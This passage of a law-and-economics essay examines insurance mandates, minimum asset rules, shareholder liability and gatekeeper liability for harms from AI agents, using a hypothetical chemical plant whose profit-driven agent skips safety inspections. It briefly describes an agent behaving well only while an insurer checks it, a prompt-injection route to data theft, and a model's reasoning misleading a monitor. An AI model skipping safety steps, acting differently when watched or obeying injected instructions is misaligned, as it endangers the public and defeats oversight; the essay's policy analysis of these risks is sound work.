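Shavell proved that when insurers observe care and charge fair premiums, a firm that must insure to reach a required total of assets and cover takes as much care as a firm whose own assets equal that total. In the $100 billion illustration, the firm with $1 billion spent nothing on care. The table shows how it would respond to different insurance requirements.

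| Required assets plus cover | Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Gain above which the firm takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $23 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $33 million |
| $50 billion | $39 million | 0.02% | $20 million | $49 million |
| $100 billion | $46 million | 0.01% | $10 million | $56 million |

A requirement to carry $10 billion of insurance leads the firm to spend $23 million on care, half the $46 million that would be best for society, because neither the firm nor its insurer would pay for the other $90 billion of harm. The requirement still cuts expected harm by 90%.

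A requirement to cover only part of the possible harm can be enough when a precaution is all-or-nothing. The chemical company in the original example would keep its inspections if its assets and insurance together had to exceed $1 billion, just as it would if it had that much in assets alone.

Requiring full cover can shut out people who can't afford the premium, even when their activity does more good than harm. Shavell considers this less of a problem for firms, which can borrow against expected profits, and concludes that full cover is desirable for them when insurers can observe care. That conclusion applies to firms that endanger outsiders. If the victims are a firm's own customers, a mandate tends to do more harm than good, because customers who expect a product to be dangerous already pay less for it.

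### If the insurer cannot see it

When an insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is, it charges the same premium regardless, and insurance can make the firm less careful. This drop in care when someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard. In Shavell's example, someone with $200,000 who could owe $100,000 buys $80,000 of cover, leaving only $20,000 of their own money at stake.

A judgment-proof party loses everything in an accident with or without cover, so insurance does not make it careless by protecting its assets. But paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. If a person with $200,000 could owe $1 million and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover, an accident costs them their remaining $170,000 instead of the full $200,000.

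This effect is small for tail risk, because cover against an unlikely loss is cheap compared with the firm's assets. If the firm with $10 billion has to buy enough cover to bring its assets plus cover to $100 billion, and the insurer can't observe its care, the premium is about $91 million. The firm's spending on care falls by only about $90,000, from $23 million. The mandate's main failure is that it leaves this spending near $23 million. An insurer that could observe the firm's care would have raised it to $46 million.

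The mandate still improves the firm's decision whether to enter. Its total cost rises from $33 million to $124 million, the cost of its activity to society, so it enters only if it gains at least that much. An insurer can therefore discourage a dangerous business without knowing how to make it safer.

Firms that can pay for the harm themselves need different treatment. Shavell's rule counts assets towards the requirement, so a firm with $100 billion would not have to buy insurance. If a law made every firm buy $20 billion of cover, and insurers could not observe care, that firm would have only $80 billion of its own at stake, and the probability of an accident would rise by a quarter. Shavell finds that where insurers cannot observe care, requiring firms to own enough assets may work better than requiring them to buy insurance.

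### What an insurer could observe about an AI agent

An agent's permissions are the easiest thing for an insurer to check, because the firm's own settings record them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that can read private data, receive content from untrusted sources and communicate with outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in the content and trick such an agent into sending the data out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this theft. The paper suggests that insurers consider this combination of abilities when deciding whom to cover and on what conditions, but current products do not appear to price it directly.

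At the chemical plant, the insurer could require controls that prevent the agent from cancelling an inspection. These controls would restrain the agent even if its objective left out premiums and the firm's liability, whereas a higher premium alone might not.

An insurer with continuous access to logs of the agent's actions could notice a missed inspection within the month and raise the premium or cancel the policy. An annual check is weaker, because an agent told to maximise profit could gain by ordering inspections while the insurer was setting the price and skipping them afterwards.

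Trout lists refusing to pay claims among the tools insurers use against policyholders who break a policy's terms, but this threat has little effect on a judgment-proof firm. The chemical company loses its $50 million in an explosion whether or not the insurer pays, and a refusal leaves the town without compensation. The insurer therefore has to enforce its conditions before an accident, and lawmakers might need to stop it from refusing to pay victims because the firm broke a condition.

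An insurer can also combine many firms' records. Ruling out a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster takes 3,000 years of operating experience. One company could not accumulate that much, but an insurer covering 300 plants that ran the same agent would have it in ten years. The insurer might also recognise a pattern in near misses that staff at each plant took for isolated mistakes. However, developers replace their models much more often than every ten years, and years of safe operation with one model may be poor evidence about its successor.

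In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes one-year policies that cover a developer's whole operation. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer began a major new training run, publicly released a model's weights, or found capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Premiums would depend on the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and how widely customers used the model. An insurer that was unsure about a model would add a surcharge, which Weil calls "a tax on opacity and misalignment", so the developer could save money by making the model easier to examine.

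Those measurements fit developers better than deployers. A developer's evaluations can show what a model can do, but not whether a chemical company has told it to maximise earnings. The chemical company's insurer would have to read the agent's instructions, which might take ten minutes, and then make sure that nobody changed them afterwards. It also could not rely on the agent's explanations of its own conduct, because Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about its surroundings also misled a monitoring system.

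### Fuel tanks and nuclear reactors

Studies of pollution suggest that insurance works best against the large, rare losses that a mandate would be meant to prevent. In Trout's review, insurance appears to reduce harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It had a weak benefit at best against small, frequent pollution, and sometimes made matters worse. One explanation is that insurers try harder when a single policy could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of attention.

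A leaking tank is still a much smaller and more familiar event than an AI catastrophe. Insurers have seen many tanks leak and know what to look for in an old one. Oil and gas drilling in Texas was also a well-understood hazard when the state required drillers to carry insurance, after which small firms' environmental record improved.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the industry was new and its worst possible accident had never happened. According to Trout, nobody would insure the earliest plants until the government intervened. In a newsletter on the history of insurance and liability, Reddy explains that operators then had to buy as much private cover as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool, American Nuclear Insurers. The pool's own engineers worked to prevent losses. Trout adds that nuclear insurance has been profitable and that the supply of cover has been stable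 or growing.

Nuclear liability insurance is good evidence that insurers can price and monitor the risk of a rare catastrophe in a new industry once the law requires coverage. It is much weaker evidence that the mandate made reactors safer, because government inspectors also supervised the plants and serious accidents have been too rare to compare insured reactors with uninsured ones.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

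In a post for LawAI, Trout argues that insurers reduce risk for ordinary commercial reasons. An insurer with safer customers can offer lower premiums and win more business, and once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Critics reply that insurers often fail to act on these motives. As Trout recounts, Abraham and Schwarcz collected cases in which insurers failed to coordinate, charged too little to gain customers, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply to AI the lessons of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches.

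Their most damaging point is that a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, which may be much less than the harm. The insurer gains by hiring lawyers if they can reduce its payouts more cheaply than better security can. Trout accepts that this has happened in cyber insurance and considers it the worst way for the approach to fail. With AI agents, an insurer might advise the chemical company to keep fewer test records that victims could use in court. Trout proposes making liability clear and strict, so that lawyers have less to argue about and preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

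Another problem is the quality of insurers' information. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, argues that cyber insurance never developed a way to verify customers' security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* is more favourable, describing insurers that send applicants a long questionnaire and charge less to those with good safeguards. It credits these insurers with improving security at countless companies.

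Both accounts could be accurate, because a questionnaire can spread good practices without proving that anyone follows them. Shavell's result holds only if the premium responds to what the firm actually does, so a questionnaire isn't enough. An AI agent's behavior could be easier to verify than a company's security practices, because a system can log every action the agent takes. But insurers competing for customers may hesitate to demand the logs if a rival will sell the same policy without them.

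### The market in 2026

Some insurers have begun to sell policies for AI risks while others refuse to cover them. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% of the positions offered cover, 20% excluded it, and the rest left it unclear whether an ordinary policy would pay. These figures overstate real cover because they rely largely on marketing material, and a contract may promise less.

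Since January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had "no plans to implement" the change immediately. According to Allen, regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests.

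Many other policies do not mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could leave claims in dispute. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

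An insurance exclusion may make a rich firm more careful, because the firm has to pay for the excluded accidents itself. If the firm has few assets, the exclusion mainly deprives its victims of compensation.

The specialised policies are small. Leung and colleagues list one from the insurer Armilla with a $25 million limit and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with a $50 million limit. If the chemical company bought the larger policy, the town could recover 2% of its losses instead of 1%, but the agent would still skip the inspections. To change the agent's choice, the company would need about $950 million of cover, 19 times the limit of the larger policy. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could provide $20 billion of cover for a single company, so the low limits probably reflect insurers' caution more than a shortage of money.

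Large developers also struggle to buy enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much as it might need for potential lawsuits. Anthropic has since told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A reserve can help them pay claims, but it doesn't bring in an insurer with its own money at risk and a reason to check their work.

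Allen proposes four government measures to develop the AI insurance market, starting with a database of AI incidents at NIST, the American standards agency. He wants insurance to speed up AI adoption. This could conflict with the aim of a mandate, because cheaper cover that did not make agents safer would lead more firms to use them and could increase the total harm. The database would serve both aims, since insurers need loss records both to reward care and to sell more policies.

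### Who should have to insure, and with whom

Trout recommends a narrow mandate for a few major developers, covering only catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover them all. Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company owned by the policyholder. A captive can organise a firm's savings, but its losses fall on the firm's own shareholders.

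He would leave routine risks out because customers already punish a developer whose product often fails them, but they have much less reason to punish it for endangering strangers. He prefers one insurer because competing insurers may charge too little for a new kind of risk in order to win customers and collect loss data. A single insurer would also get the full benefit of any safety research it paid for, while a competing insurer would share that benefit with its rivals. American car insurers overcame this problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

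If there were only one insurer, developers could not go elsewhere if it overcharged them or misjudged a precaution. Trout therefore favours a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual of AI developers should enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

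A mutual could reduce the pressure to race. In the earlier example, a developer rejected a worthwhile delay because it would have lost business to competitors. If the mutual required every member to delay, no member would fall behind another. However, members could still fall behind a foreign developer outside the mutual, and they might prefer to agree on weak standards that slowed nobody. Most of the money behind the policies would come from the developers themselves, so a mutual would add less outside capital than a commercial insurer.

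Trout and Dattani work for AIUC, which sells the kinds of standards, audits and risk models that their article for Transformer recommends. AIUC could profit from a mandate, so their evidence on insurers' performance deserves extra scrutiny, although Trout's review also includes the critics' main examples.

A mandate limited to developers would not apply to the chemical company. If the company's agent followed instructions exactly, a court might find that the model was not defective, in which case the developer's insurer would owe the town nothing. Requiring every deployer to buy insurance would be expensive and mostly pointless, since few of them can cause a catastrophe. Legislators could instead require insurance for specific dangerous activities, such as running a chemical plant, whether a person or an AI makes the decisions.

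Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, as an alternative to private auditing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, the largest developers would have to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, and so could pick lenient ones. A lenient insurer, by contrast, would lose money when accidents happened. With mandatory insurance, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

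### When one fault reaches every policyholder

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million policies to 1,000 firms, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full claim in any year. It expects one claim a year, so it has to charge each firm about $50,000. If the accidents are independent, more than five claims will arrive in the same year only about once in 1,700 years, so $250 million will almost always cover a year's claims.

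If all 1,000 firms use the same model and the danger is a single flaw in it, the average cost is unchanged, but the claims arrive together. In 999 years out of 1,000 nobody claims, and in the remaining year the insurer owes $50 billion. An insurer with only $250 million is then judgment-proof itself. Its expected payment is $250,000 a year, so it could profitably sell each policy for little more than $250. Firms would satisfy the mandate at half a per cent of the proper price, and their premiums would give them almost no reason to take care.

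Leung and colleagues consider this concentration on a few models the only problem in their survey that is new to insurance. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who fears "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from one AI provider's mistake. Regulators usually rely on solvency rules to keep insurers from promising more than they can pay. But a regulator applying those rules here would have to know how many policies depended on the same model, including models hidden inside other companies' software.

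Insurers can protect themselves by capping their total payments for any one provider's failure, or by excluding such failures. Leung and colleagues expect to see these limits before any government programme. The limits would keep the insurer solvent but remove cover from one of the disasters that most justify a mandate. Firms could lower the risk by using different models, although an insurer would have to check that the models didn't share a flaw.

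AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends bringing in more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive interest in ordinary years and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Some bonds pay out based on actual insured losses, and others based on something easier to measure, such as the strength of an earthquake. Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on such a measure for AI, since a long outage might cost little while a subtle error might cost billions.

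Governments can raise more money than any insurer. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposed combining mandatory private insurance for developers with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the largest losses. Trout (2024) preferred to have the government insure developers directly and charge each one according to its risk. Charging for risk is essential because free public cover would weaken developers' incentive to take care, as an expected bailout would. Trout conceded that even governments are judgment-proof when the threat is to human survival.

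An American programme already shares the cost of terrorist attacks between insurers and the government, up to $100 billion a year. It is due to expire in 2027, and FDD (2025) urged Congress to use the renewal to create a similar programme for cyber insurance.

Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for the most extreme disasters, so premiums are unlikely to reflect them. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. He argues that precautions against insurable accidents, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, largely prevent catastrophes too.

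This argument is persuasive for precautions that make any serious failure less likely, but it does not hold for those that only keep a disaster from growing. In the earlier illustration, a $10 million containment system reduced the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion. An insurer with a $20 billion limit would pay the same amount with or without the system, so it would have no reason to reward the firm for installing it.

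### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers also have very little experience of AI losses. None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published loss history, and Armilla and AIUC had sold such policies for less than two years. A companion study compared insurance products with 3,054 recorded AI incidents and found little connection between the risks covered and the incidents recorded. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

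Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and formed pools to cover nuclear power when the industry was new. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover, and it can charge more when it has little evidence. Trout's case studies partly support this. Insurers have priced dangers fairly well when they knew what could happen but not how often. Their worst failures involved events they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Rare failures of AI agents may well include other events that insurers have not considered.

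Cautiously high premiums can also reduce the activity level before insurers know enough to improve care. Suppose an insurer knows so little about the $1 billion firm in the illustration that it assumes a 1% chance of an accident whatever the firm does. It would charge about $990 million for $99 billion of cover. The firm would probably give up the activity, even if proper care would have made it worthwhile, and a richer firm that carried on would get no discount for being careful.

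Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that insurers practise on hypothetical disasters. Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All insurers except some small ones have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. The terrorism programme that runs the exercise costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

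A similar exercise for AI would make insurers consider disasters they might otherwise overlook, which addresses the weakness in Trout's case studies. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might spread worldwide and set off others, so a scenario as specific as the plane crash could miss most of the damage. They argue that parts of the estimates would still be useful, because a cyberattack destroys much the same things whether or not AI is involved.

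In these exercises insurers estimate how much an event would cost, but a premium also depends on how likely the event is. Two insurers might agree that the chemical explosion would do about $5 billion of harm but differ by a factor of a hundred on how likely the agent is to let it happen. An AI exercise could ask each insurer to quote a premium for the plant with an agent that can cancel inspections and another with an agent that can't. The difference would show how much the company could save on premiums by restricting its agent.

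## Minimum asset requirements and wider shareholder liability

A minimum asset requirement sets how much a party must own before it may engage in an activity. An official can enforce it without estimating how likely an agent is to let a plant explode, a probability on which two insurers may differ by a factor of a hundred. If anyone running a plant like the chemical company's had to own $1 billion, the company with $50 million could not run one, with or without an AI agent.

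A minimum asset requirement works by keeping out the firms with the least to lose, which are also the least careful. But it doesn't make firms that already qualify more careful. In the $100 billion illustration, a firm with $10 billion in assets spends $23 million on care whether or not the law requires it to hold those assets.

A firm that raises money to qualify is an exception. If the firm with $1 billion sold $9 billion of new shares and kept the cash, it would have ten times as much to lose, and its spending on care would rise from nothing to $23 million. Shavell notes that this is the only benefit of an asset requirement in an earlier model by Pitchford.

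### When keeping firms out is worthwhile

In Shavell's 2005 model, the state can see what people own but not how careful they are or how much they gain. Let E(g) be the average gain from the activity among everyone who might take part, h the harm an accident would do, and p(0) its probability when nobody takes care. Some asset requirement is better than none if, and only if,

E(g) < p(0)h

A minimum asset requirement just above zero excludes only people who own almost nothing. With so little to lose, they would take no care and would all take part, however little they gained. Excluding each of them prevents expected harm of p(0)h and forgoes an average gain of E(g).

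The chemical plant fails this test because without inspections it earns $11 million a year and causes $5 million of expected harm, so closing it would cost society $6 million a year. A requirement could still help if a richer company bought the plant and restored the inspections, since it would then earn $10 million without the added risk. Such sales don't occur in the model because each person's gain is their own, like the pleasure of driving. In Texas, larger drillers took over most of the production that small firms gave up when the state required them to insure.

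Shavell also proved that the best requirement is always below the full harm. A firm that owns slightly less than the harm has almost perfect incentives, so admitting it does hardly any damage even if it should have stayed out, while excluding it when its activity is worthwhile loses a real gain. Suppose every firm in the $100 billion illustration would gain $60 million from the activity. A firm with $46 billion would spend $38 million on care and leave $22 million of expected harm, which together equal its gain. Only richer firms would do more good than harm, so $46 billion is the best requirement, even though a firm that just met it could pay for less than half of the accident.

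### Assets or insurance

If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Shavell proves this by replacing any asset requirement with an insurance requirement whose premium would use up exactly the required assets. The same people are too poor to take part, but many of those who remain now have to buy cover, and they take more care to keep the premium down.

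If insurers can't observe care, either a minimum asset requirement or an insurance requirement may be better. In the example that favours insurance, an accident does 100 of harm and has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. Expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset requirement must be at least 50 to keep the others out, because anyone with less expects to pay less than 5 and would take part for a gain of 5. It therefore also excludes people who would gain 15 but own less than 50. If the law instead requires assets and insurance that together total 100, taking part costs everyone 10 in premiums and expected losses. People who would gain 5 then choose not to take part, and those who would gain 15 can take part if they own at least 10, the premium for full cover.

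In the example that favours the asset rule, half of the people own 20 and half own 50. Within each group, half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. Spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of the same accident from 15% to 10%, so the activity's expected cost to society is 12.49 when people are careful and 15 when they are not. Only careful people who gain 13 should take part. An asset requirement of 50 produces this behaviour among those it admits. Care reduces their expected payments by 2.50, slightly more than it costs, and their total expected cost of 7.49 deters anyone who would gain only 5.

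Insurance cannot match this result if the insurer can't see who is careful. People with assets of 20 never take care, since it would save them at most 1. To keep them all out of the activity, the required total of assets and cover must exceed about 87, so that a 15% chance of losing it outweighs a gain of 13. But people with assets of 50 would then have to insure too, and even a premium based on careful behaviour would leave them with only about 46 to lose. Care would save them 2.32, less than it costs, so they would stop taking it. The activity would then cost them more than 13, and nobody would take part. Under any lower requirement, careless people would take part and cause expected harm of 15 for a gain of 13 or less.

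This second result depends on a difference of 0.01 between the savings from care and its cost, and on an accident being likely enough to make premiums expensive. Premiums for tail risk are too small to reduce care much. A better argument for an asset requirement on AI is that it can work before insurers are willing to sell enough cover.

### Requirements for deployers and developers

A minimum asset requirement for deployers can apply to specific dangerous activities. A $1 billion requirement for plants like the chemical company's would allow only firms with a financial reason to keep the inspections to operate them, though each firm would still have to make its agent include damages in its decisions. The official would also need to know what the agent is allowed to do, because a company could give its purchasing agent control of the plant in an afternoon. The possible harm would then rise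 from a bad order to a destroyed town, while the company's assets stayed the same.

An asset requirement for developers can give them a reason to take precautions that only they can take, such as the $200,000 change to the agent that would make an explosion ten times less likely. A developer liable for the explosion would make this change if it had more than about $222 million to lose. But if one flaw affected all its customers, the same money would have to cover all of them.

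A $20 billion requirement would probably exclude the smaller start-ups without changing how the richest developers behave. Trout doubts that holding so much cash would change the leading developers' behavior, and the theory predicts no change for any company that already has it.

### A fund for the agent itself

A third possibility is to have the agent itself hold the money. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, describes Pagallo's proposal for a "digital peculium", modelled on the fund that Roman slaves managed for their owners, as an alternative to making robots legal persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems with property would have something to lose and could therefore be deterred. Even if the agent valued its fund, it would at best behave like a firm with the same assets, so an agent with $100 million would still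 skip the chemical plant's inspections.

The effect on the company depends on whether the fund replaces its liability or adds to it. Skipping the inspections earns the chemical company an extra $1 million. The table shows what the company and its agent together would expect to lose each year by skipping them, both for the original company and for the one that owns $10 billion. It assumes that shareholders put new money into a $100 million fund.

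| Rule | Company with $50 million | Company with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company liable, no fund | $50,000: skips | $5 million: inspects |
| Fund replaces the company's liability | $100,000: skips | $100,000: skips |
| Fund added to the company's liability | $150,000: skips | $5 million: inspects |

The replacement rule doubles what victims of the poor company could collect, but it removes the rich company's reason to be careful. A replacement fund would have to exceed $1 billion to preserve the inspections. A company could also divide one job among many agents, each with its own small fund, as taxi owners divided their fleets among many companies.

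In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner makes the same objection to treating robots as separate legal entities. A compulsory fund would work like a company's minimum capital, but he considers compulsory insurance more efficient. Either way, manufacturers and users would escape liability for anything above the limit. Wagner argues that lawmakers who want to cap this liability should debate the cap openly rather than introduce it through the idea of an electronic person.

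Roman law sometimes made masters liable beyond the fund. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) describes six remedies for people who did business with slaves, three of which made the master liable without limit. These three covered dealings within a slave's appointment as a ship's captain, dealings within an appointment as a shop manager, and specific transactions the master had ordered. The cap applied mainly when a slave traded independently with the fund. A company that appoints an AI agent to run its plant looks much more like a master who appointed a shop manager than one whose slave traded independently, so the Roman precedent arguably supports holding the company fully liable.

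These remedies also concerned contracts. A merchant could ask about a slave's fund before extending credit, but people living beside a chemical plant have no contract with its agent. Cursi (2026), in *IA*, considers the Roman slave an inadequate parallel for attributing liability to machines.

The fund is more useful when victims cannot tell whom to sue. Wagner assumes in his objection that manufacturers sell robots as closed packages. If users can combine hardware and software from different companies, he would let victims claim from the robot's insurer, which would then pursue whoever was responsible. AI agents already resemble this case, since one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third supply the data. A fund could pay the first claims quickly while every company behind the agent remained liable for the rest. It would also provide some money if an agent kept running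 after its owner had died or disappeared.

### What a fixed requirement cannot do

No company could own enough to cover every catastrophe. An asset requirement smaller than the full harm can still lead a company to take an all-or-nothing precaution such as the inspections, but it does much less to encourage containment.

A minimum asset requirement is hard to set. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argue that no single figure suits every industry, firm size and technology, and that new technology can quickly change how much harm a firm could cause. They expect regulators to settle on minimum levels suited to the smallest and safest firms. New York taxis usually carried the legal minimum of insurance, a small fraction of the loss from a serious crash.

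Large incumbents would gain from a high requirement because it would exclude their smaller rivals. Hazardous waste disposal in the United States is an example. In the 1970s many small firms with very little capital did this work. A 1976 law required them to have assets or insurance, and the Superfund law of 1980 extended liability for clean-ups to owners and operators, which courts sometimes took to include customers, lenders and parent companies. Fewer, larger and better-funded firms then came to dominate the industry. Hansmann and Kraakman treat this as evidence that combining asset requirements with wider liability works, but it doesn't establish how much safer the work became or which law caused the change. Shavell's model includes the gains that excluded firms lose but not the higher prices their customers might pay once competition weakens.

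Companies can also move assets or pledge them to lenders. A regulator would therefore have to count only what victims could collect after secured lenders were paid, and to keep checking, since a company that meets the requirement one month can pay out its assets as dividends the next. A disaster might make an AI company's own models worthless, so a developer that counted them towards the requirement could meet it beforehand and still be unable to compensate victims.

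### Making shareholders pay the rest

A minimum asset requirement tries to ensure that a company has enough money to pay damages itself. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay whatever damages the company could not, each in proportion to the shares they owned. If a hotel fire did $200 million more harm than the hotel company could pay for, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the usual rule for partnerships, a victim could demand the entire $200 million from that investor.

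The proportional rule answers the usual objection that unlimited liability would ruin the stock market. If one shareholder might have to pay for all the others, everyone would need to know how rich the others were, and a share would be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to a poor one. Under a proportional rule, the risk depends only on how many shares an investor holds, and investors can still reduce it by holding shares in many companies. Banks and suppliers could still claim only the company's own assets, because they can assess the risk and charge for it before they deal with the company.

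Shareholders might try to escape liability by selling as soon as a plant exploded. To prevent this, Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. They also think collecting from shareholders is practical. In their example, a small investor has put 5% of a $100,000 portfolio into a company whose unpaid damages are five times its value. The investor would owe $25,000, which is a serious loss but one they could pay.

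Some history supports wider shareholder liability. California imposed proportional unlimited liability on shareholders from 1849 to 1931, and its industry still grew. But accidents large enough to bankrupt a big company were rare then, so this is better evidence that companies can raise money under such a rule than that the rule prevents disasters.

Unlimited shareholder liability could change decisions at a company like Anthropic that an asset requirement would not. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion and victims could collect $210 billion from it, a $3.5 trillion catastrophe would leave shareholders owing the remaining $3.29 trillion. Someone with $5,000 of shares would lose them and owe about $11,000 more. In the earlier example, shareholders rejected delaying a model's release because the delay would cost $30 billion and save them only $15 billion in expected losses. With unlimited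 liability, it would save them about $48 billion, so they would prefer to wait. They would also have a reason to limit the size of a disaster, which a high valuation alone does not give them, because every extra dollar of harm would add to what they owe.

These incentives work only if investors expect to pay and share prices reflect the danger. Hansmann and Kraakman compare the small investor's loss to an ordinary market fluctuation, which is reasonable when one company fails alone. But a $3.5 trillion disaster would probably also reduce the value of shareholders' other investments just when they had to pay. Foreign courts might also refuse to enforce judgments against shareholders in their countries.

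The rule would have a simpler effect on the manufacturer that put its chemical plant into an AI-run subsidiary with $10 million. As the only shareholder, the manufacturer would owe everything the subsidiary could not pay. Skipping the inspections would no longer be profitable, so the manufacturer would have a strong reason to check what the agent was doing.

Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, considers reform of this kind politically hopeless, since legislatures had spent two decades extending limited liability to new kinds of business. He adds that sophisticated investors would restructure companies to escape it. He expects that if liability depended on having enough shares to control a company, large investors would cut their stakes and stop supervising managers. The proportional rule has no such threshold, but Hansmann and Kraakman accept that it would still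 make large stakes in risky companies less attractive. Glynn would hold the highest-ranking officers liable instead, though few officers could pay for much of the damage from a catastrophe.

The most serious form of evasion is selling a dangerous business to someone with little else to lose, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call a "high roller". In 1990 a Texas oilman offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the risk of a spill, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland. Hansmann and Kraakman expect such people to be scarce, because a buyer would need enough money to attract lenders, few other assets, a taste for risk and the skill to run the business. AI agents could make such buyers more common by supplying the skill. A service that rents its computing power also requires much less of the buyer's own money than a chemical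 plant.

Hansmann and Kraakman therefore support minimum asset or insurance requirements, in addition to shareholder liability, in industries that attract high rollers. A buyer who had to put up $1 billion for the chemical plant would no longer gain by letting the agent skip the inspections.

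## Liability for gatekeepers, lenders and fellow developers

The chemical company needs a developer to supply its agent, a bank to lend it money and directors to approve the arrangement, and any of them could refuse. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have disrupted by refusing to cooperate. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

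### Choosing a gatekeeper

One reason for a state to involve others, rather than only punish the wrongdoer directly, is that the wrongdoer can't pay. Raising the chemical company's fine above $50 million would achieve nothing, so the state would have to find dangerous plants before they exploded, which is expensive. A business that already deals with the company may notice the danger sooner and at less cost.

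In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang sets out Kraakman's three conditions for a good gatekeeper. It must be able to detect and stop misconduct, it must do so more cheaply than the state, and it should already have its own reason to try. An auditor checking a company about to sell shares seems to meet all three. It reads the accounts before investors do, can refuse to approve them, and has a reason to catch fraud because investors will distrust its other clients if it misses one.

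Kraakman adds that a gatekeeper's assets and expertise matter, and that against deliberate wrongdoers much depends on how easily they can find a less scrupulous gatekeeper. Suppose the law makes developers pay whatever the chemical company can't. A rich developer that supplies an agent able to skip inspections expects to pay $4.95 million a year, so it wouldn't supply one for less. A developer with only $20 million in assets expects to pay $20,000 a year. It could sell the same agent for little more than that, and the company would pay the price out of the $1 million it gains by skipping inspections. Gatekeeper liability can therefore fail for the same reason as the company's own liability, unless the law also keeps judgment-proof gatekeepers out of the market.

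Gatekeepers must also be able to tell dangerous clients from safe ones. Huang describes Hamdani's argument that if they can't, liability raises the price for everyone and drives the good clients away. Suppose one chemical company in ten would let its agent skip inspections. A developer that could not identify these companies would add $495,000 to every customer's annual bill. Some careful companies would stop buying, which would make the remaining customers more dangerous on average and push the price up again. If only reckless companies were left, the surcharge would be $4.95 million, and they would stop buying too.

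A gatekeeper may also refuse whole groups of customers to avoid checking each one. Huang cites banks that left Caribbean countries because of their duty to screen for money laundering. A developer might similarly refuse to serve any chemical plant, including plants that an AI agent would make safer.

### The candidates for AI decisions

The table applies Kraakman's tests to five parties that could stop the chemical company from using an agent that skips inspections.

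| Gatekeeper | What it can see of the danger | What it can withhold | Could it pay $5 billion? | How the company could go round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The agent's instructions and actions, if the model runs on the developer's service | The model | The richest could | Use a poorer developer, or a model it can download |
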